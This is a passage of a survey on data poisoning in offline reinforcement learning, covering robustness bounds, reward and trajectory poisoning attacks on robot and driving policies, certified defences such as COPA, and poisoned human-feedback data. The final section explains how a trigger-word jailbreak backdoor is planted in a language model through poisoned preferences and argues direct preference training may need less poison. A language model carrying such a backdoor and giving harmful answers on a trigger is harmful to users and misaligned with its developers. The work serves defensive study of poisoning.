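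The lower bound holds even if the attacker can change only rewards and knows how often each combination appears but hasn't seen the actual records. It also holds if the learner chose how to collect the data, as long as it had to choose before it had any information about the environment.

Zhang and colleagues then built a learner that comes close to this limit when the data covers everything well. It estimates the value of each action using regression that tolerates some false records. Their upper bound on the loss from poisoning grows in proportion to d × ε, as the lower bound does, but with H³ instead of H. For a ten-step task, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100.

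When coverage has gaps, the learner subtracts a penalty from its estimates for poorly covered actions. This lowers its estimate for a treatment with only three results, even if all three are excellent. The learner can then do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers reasonably well, but the loss grows with the square root of ε. If ε is 0.01%, its square root is 1%, so at small poisoning rates this guarantee is much weaker than one where the loss is proportional to ε.

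*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends such guarantees beyond linear environments. If the total corruption over n records is C, the loss it causes is proportional to C/n. Total corruption on the order of √n (1,000 for a million records) therefore does no more harm, up to constants, than the uncertainty from limited data.

### When the learner can't test a suspicion

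The cautious learner needs to know roughly how much of the data might be corrupted. Zhang and colleagues proved that every learner needs this information when the data's coverage is incomplete.

A dataset might contain 10,000 records of two treatments. Treatment A appears in 100 of them, all recorded as successes. Treatment B appears in the other 9,900, half of them recorded as successes. A may be excellent, but the records would look the same if A never worked and an attacker had changed all 100 of its results, which is 1% of the dataset.

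A learner that does well on clean data has to choose A, and in the second case it loses 0.5 per patient. A learner that allows for 1% poisoning can reject A, but it gives up an excellent treatment if the data is clean. A learner that could run its own trial would give A to a few more patients and see how well it works, unless the attacker could falsify those results too. This is why Zhang and colleagues consider the offline problem strictly harder.

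When the data covers every combination well, the learner doesn't need to know ε. So a developer who can pay for more data may get more protection by filling gaps than by adding records of common situations.

### Attacks on policies learned by neural networks

The proofs above mostly concern small or linear environments, but Xu and colleagues tested their 2024 black-box reward attack on neural networks that learn to control simulated robots. Their attacker sees the whole dataset but doesn't know which learning method the victim will use. The attack raises the recorded rewards where behaviour resembles that of a bad policy and lowers them where it resembles that of good policies.

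The budget limits both the change to any one reward and the total change. The total is enough to reverse the sign of a randomly chosen 30% of the rewards, so the attacker needs extensive access, such as a dishonest data supplier would have. The table gives benchmark scores after training, and lower scores mean more damage. "Mixed" data comes from a moderate and an expert policy, and "replay" data includes behaviour from throughout a policy's training.

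| Robot and data | No attack | 30% reversed at random | Xu and colleagues' attack | All rewards reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker2D, one moderate policy | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker2D, replay | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
| Hopper, replay | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

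The combined score fell by 32% under the new attack and by 15% under random reversal. The new attack did more damage than random reversal and two attacks the researchers adapted from earlier work in four of the six settings. One of the adapted attacks cut the HalfCheetah replay score to 1.7, so attacks can do far more damage than the black-box attack did.

Walker2D kept most of its score on the moderate policy's data even with every reward reversed. Xu and colleagues explain that offline learners tend to stick to recorded behaviour whatever the rewards. If the dataset shows only one fairly good way of walking, false rewards can't easily teach the robot to fall over. But this protection is unreliable, since reversing all the rewards cut the score to 17 or less in the other five settings.

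An attacker can also change the recorded behaviour itself. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025) looked for rare sequences of behaviour and altered them to resemble common ones (*Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). In driving data, for example, turns are much rarer than driving straight ahead, but a car must learn to turn to avoid crashing. The attacker needs access to the data and can train a policy on it before attacking, but doesn't need to understand the task.

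The attack altered 1% of the data and changed the numbers in each altered record by at most about 5%. Across four tasks and four learning methods, the average reward fell by 83%. It fell by 90% when the attacker first trained a policy and used its internal representation to group similar behaviour. In the driving task alone, the drops were 68% and 85%, respectively.

Zhou and colleagues explain the damage through coverage. If a policy chooses each action in a sequence at most C times as often as the data does, it can choose a sequence of l actions up to C^l times as often. Their upper limit on the learner's error grows by the same factor. When C is 2 and l is 5, the factor is 32, as in the drug example.

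Their own tests only partly support this explanation. In one task, altering runs of consecutive steps cut the reward by 85%, and altering scattered steps from the same sequences cut it by 83%. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them. If missing coverage were the only cause, deletion should have done about as much harm, so the false records probably also do damage.

They also limited how much of the dataset the attacker could see. With access to only 1% of it, the attack still cut the reward by 70% in the one task tested. The same test includes a 5% poisoning rate, but an attacker who can reach only 1% of a dataset can't poison 5% of it, so the rates may refer to the accessible part. If so, the attacker who poisoned 1% changed only 0.01% of the whole dataset, and a result that strong would need confirmation.

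*BAFFLE* (2022) hides backdoors in offline reinforcement learning datasets. Zhou and colleagues point out that this attacker needs control over both training and testing, and they report that their own attack was as effective at a 1% poisoning rate as BAFFLE was at 10%. However, their attacker wants the policy to fail all the time, not just when a trigger appears.

### Where to spend a limited amount of change

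Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, recommend that an attacker who can make only a fixed total amount of change divide it among records in proportion to how badly each one fits the learner's current estimates. They measure this error as the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value the learner expected.

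Suppose one record has a misfit of 9, nine others have a misfit of 1, and the attacker's squared changes can add up to at most 90. The total effect is the sum of each record's misfit times its change. Changing every record by 3 gives a total effect of 3 × 18 = 54. Changing the first record by 9 and the others by 1 uses the same budget and gives 81 + 9 = 90, but it makes the first record much more unusual than the rest.

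On Walker2D, this attack cut the reward of one learning method, CQL, from 3,718 to 681. An attack with the same limit for every selected record cut it to 929, and random changes cut it only to 3,152. Another method, IQL, lost only about a third of its reward, which fell from 1,779 to 1,197. The choice of learning method therefore made more difference than the choice between the two best attacks. In one of the seven CQL settings, the simpler of those two attacks did slightly more damage.

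Qiu and colleagues claim that their changes escape detection, but they report no detection test. They name three tasks but give results only for Walker2D. They state each budget as a pair of numbers without explaining what the numbers mean. CQL lost 82% of its reward with a budget of 0.01 and 0.5, and 28% with 0.1 and 0.05. The two numbers always multiply to about 0.005, so they may be the share of records altered and the size of each change. If so, large changes to a few records did far more damage than small changes to many.

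### Certificates for policies

These experiments don't establish how much poisoning a policy is certain to withstand. To provide such a guarantee, COPA, a framework by Wu and colleagues, adapts the majority vote to offline reinforcement learning. Policies trained on separate sets of trajectories vote on every action. Each trajectory is kept whole, so a false one can mislead only one policy, however many of its steps are false.

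COPA can guarantee that the policy will take the same action in a given state, such as braking when a pedestrian appears, or that its total reward will not fall below a minimum. The minimum is harder to calculate than the first guarantee, because one changed action leads to a new state, where the votes may be closer and another action easier to change. COPA therefore searches through all the paths that the attacker could cause.

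A close vote at a critical moment is vulnerable to poisoning. If 50 policies vote 26 to 24 for braking, changing one vote produces a tie. Wu and colleagues therefore also count votes from the preceding states, assuming that the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. If the last four votes were 38 to 12, 36 to 14, 34 to 16 and 26 to 24, braking leads by 68 in total. A poisoned policy can reduce this lead by at most eight, by changing its vote in all four states, so the decision withstands at least eight poisoned policies. However, counting earlier votes slows the reaction when the right action changes suddenly.

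COPA's search for the minimum reward works only when the environment contains no chance and the policy has a limited list of actions. Liu and colleagues removed both restrictions by using differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Suppose an attacker may change r records. Let λ be the corresponding limit on how far the probabilities of different trained policies can shift, and δ a small allowance for exceptions. If total rewards lie between 0 and b, then:

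reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−λ) × (reward without poisoning − b × δ)

When λ is 0.69 and δ is close to zero, the policy keeps at least half its reward. Changing more records makes λ larger and the guarantee weaker, while adding more noise has the opposite effect.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on two million transitions from each of two Atari games. They guarantee at least half the reward with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned in Freeway (70 of 976) and 2.05% in Breakout (about 75 of 3,648). The guarantee applies to the average over many noisy training runs, so a particular trained policy could do worse.

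They compare the 7.17% with 0.008% for COPA, but 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the figure probably comes from a dataset of another size. COPA's reward guarantee also covered only the first 400 of Freeway's 2,000 steps, because the search became too large. The ratio of almost 900 between the two percentages therefore means little, though the new method does improve on COPA by covering whole games.

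The guarantees for single actions allow a better comparison, because Liu and colleagues ran both methods on the same data. The table shows results for one learning method, DQN. The last column gives the number of changed trajectories that the chosen action withstands, averaged over the steps of a game.

| Game and method | Reward without an attack | Trajectories withstood |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | 10.1 |
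| Freeway, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, high noise | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Breakout, medium noise | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, high noise | 268.4 | 16.9 |

At about the same reward, the new method's guarantee is nearly six times as large on Freeway but only slightly larger on Breakout. Without noise or voting, the rewards would be 20.1 on Freeway and 385.4 on Breakout, so every guarantee lowers the reward. The counts are not quite equivalent, because Wu and colleagues count a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

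Even within one method, the percentage of corrupted data a policy can withstand depends on whether one counts trajectories or transitions. For the same guaranteed reward, Liu and colleagues' policies withstood about ten times as many altered transitions as trajectories. If that ratio held for Freeway, protection against the 70 altered trajectories (7%) would correspond to protection against about 700 altered transitions out of two million (0.035%).

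### Poisoned human preferences

Developers also train language models on recorded human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. The language model then writes new answers, and training adjusts its weights so that its answers score higher. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy and each answer is an action.

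A common formula connects the scores with the choices:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A's score is two points higher, the formula gives an 88% chance that people prefer A. An attacker who reverses some comparisons or adds false ones can make the reward model give high scores to bad answers. Xu and colleagues consider this access plausible because the developer chooses the prompts but other people provide the feedback.

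Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who poisons human feedback data to plant a backdoor. The backdoor is meant to make the model give harmful answers it would otherwise refuse when one trigger word is added to any prompt. Earlier backdoors in language models had narrower effects, and Rando and Tramèr found this one significantly harder to plant with common techniques. They also examined which design choices in the training process contribute to this difficulty.

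The two stages suggest a reason. Poisoned comparisons first have to teach the reward model to favour harmful answers when the trigger is present. Then, as with backdoors in other reinforcement learners, the language model has to produce such answers during training, because the reward model scores only what the language model writes. Suppose training uses 20,000 prompts, 1% of which contain the trigger, and the model initially gives a harmful answer to one in 1,000 of those. In one pass, it would give 0.2 harmful answers to them on average, so the reward model would probably have none to reward.

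An attacker could therefore fully corrupt the reward model but fail to corrupt the language model trained with it, because the share of poison that is enough for the first may not be enough for the second. Anyone who quotes a poisoning rate for human feedback needs to say which model the attack changed.

Theory offers little reassurance for preference data so far. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) uses Zhang and colleagues' robust learner to bound the loss when some of the preference data is false. For linear environments, one of its guarantees requires a number of records at least on the order of:

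H^1.5 × d⁵ / ε³

With ten steps, ten features and 1% poisoning, the requirement is about three trillion records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It may reflect the method of proof more than the real difficulty of the problem, but no developer could collect that many human judgements.

Direct preference training has no separate reward model. It uses the same formula for the comparisons, but replaces an answer's score with a measure of how much more likely the language model has become to write that answer since training began, so fitting the formula changes the language model directly. The harmful answer is already written out in the poisoned record, so the model doesn't have to produce it by chance before training can reinforce it.

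This makes the attack more like poisoning supervised fine-tuning, where a few dozen to a few hundred examples have often been enough. Other things being equal, an attacker should then need less poison than with a separate reward model. The comparison would have to use the same preference data, trigger and starting model for both methods, since each can change how much poison is needed.
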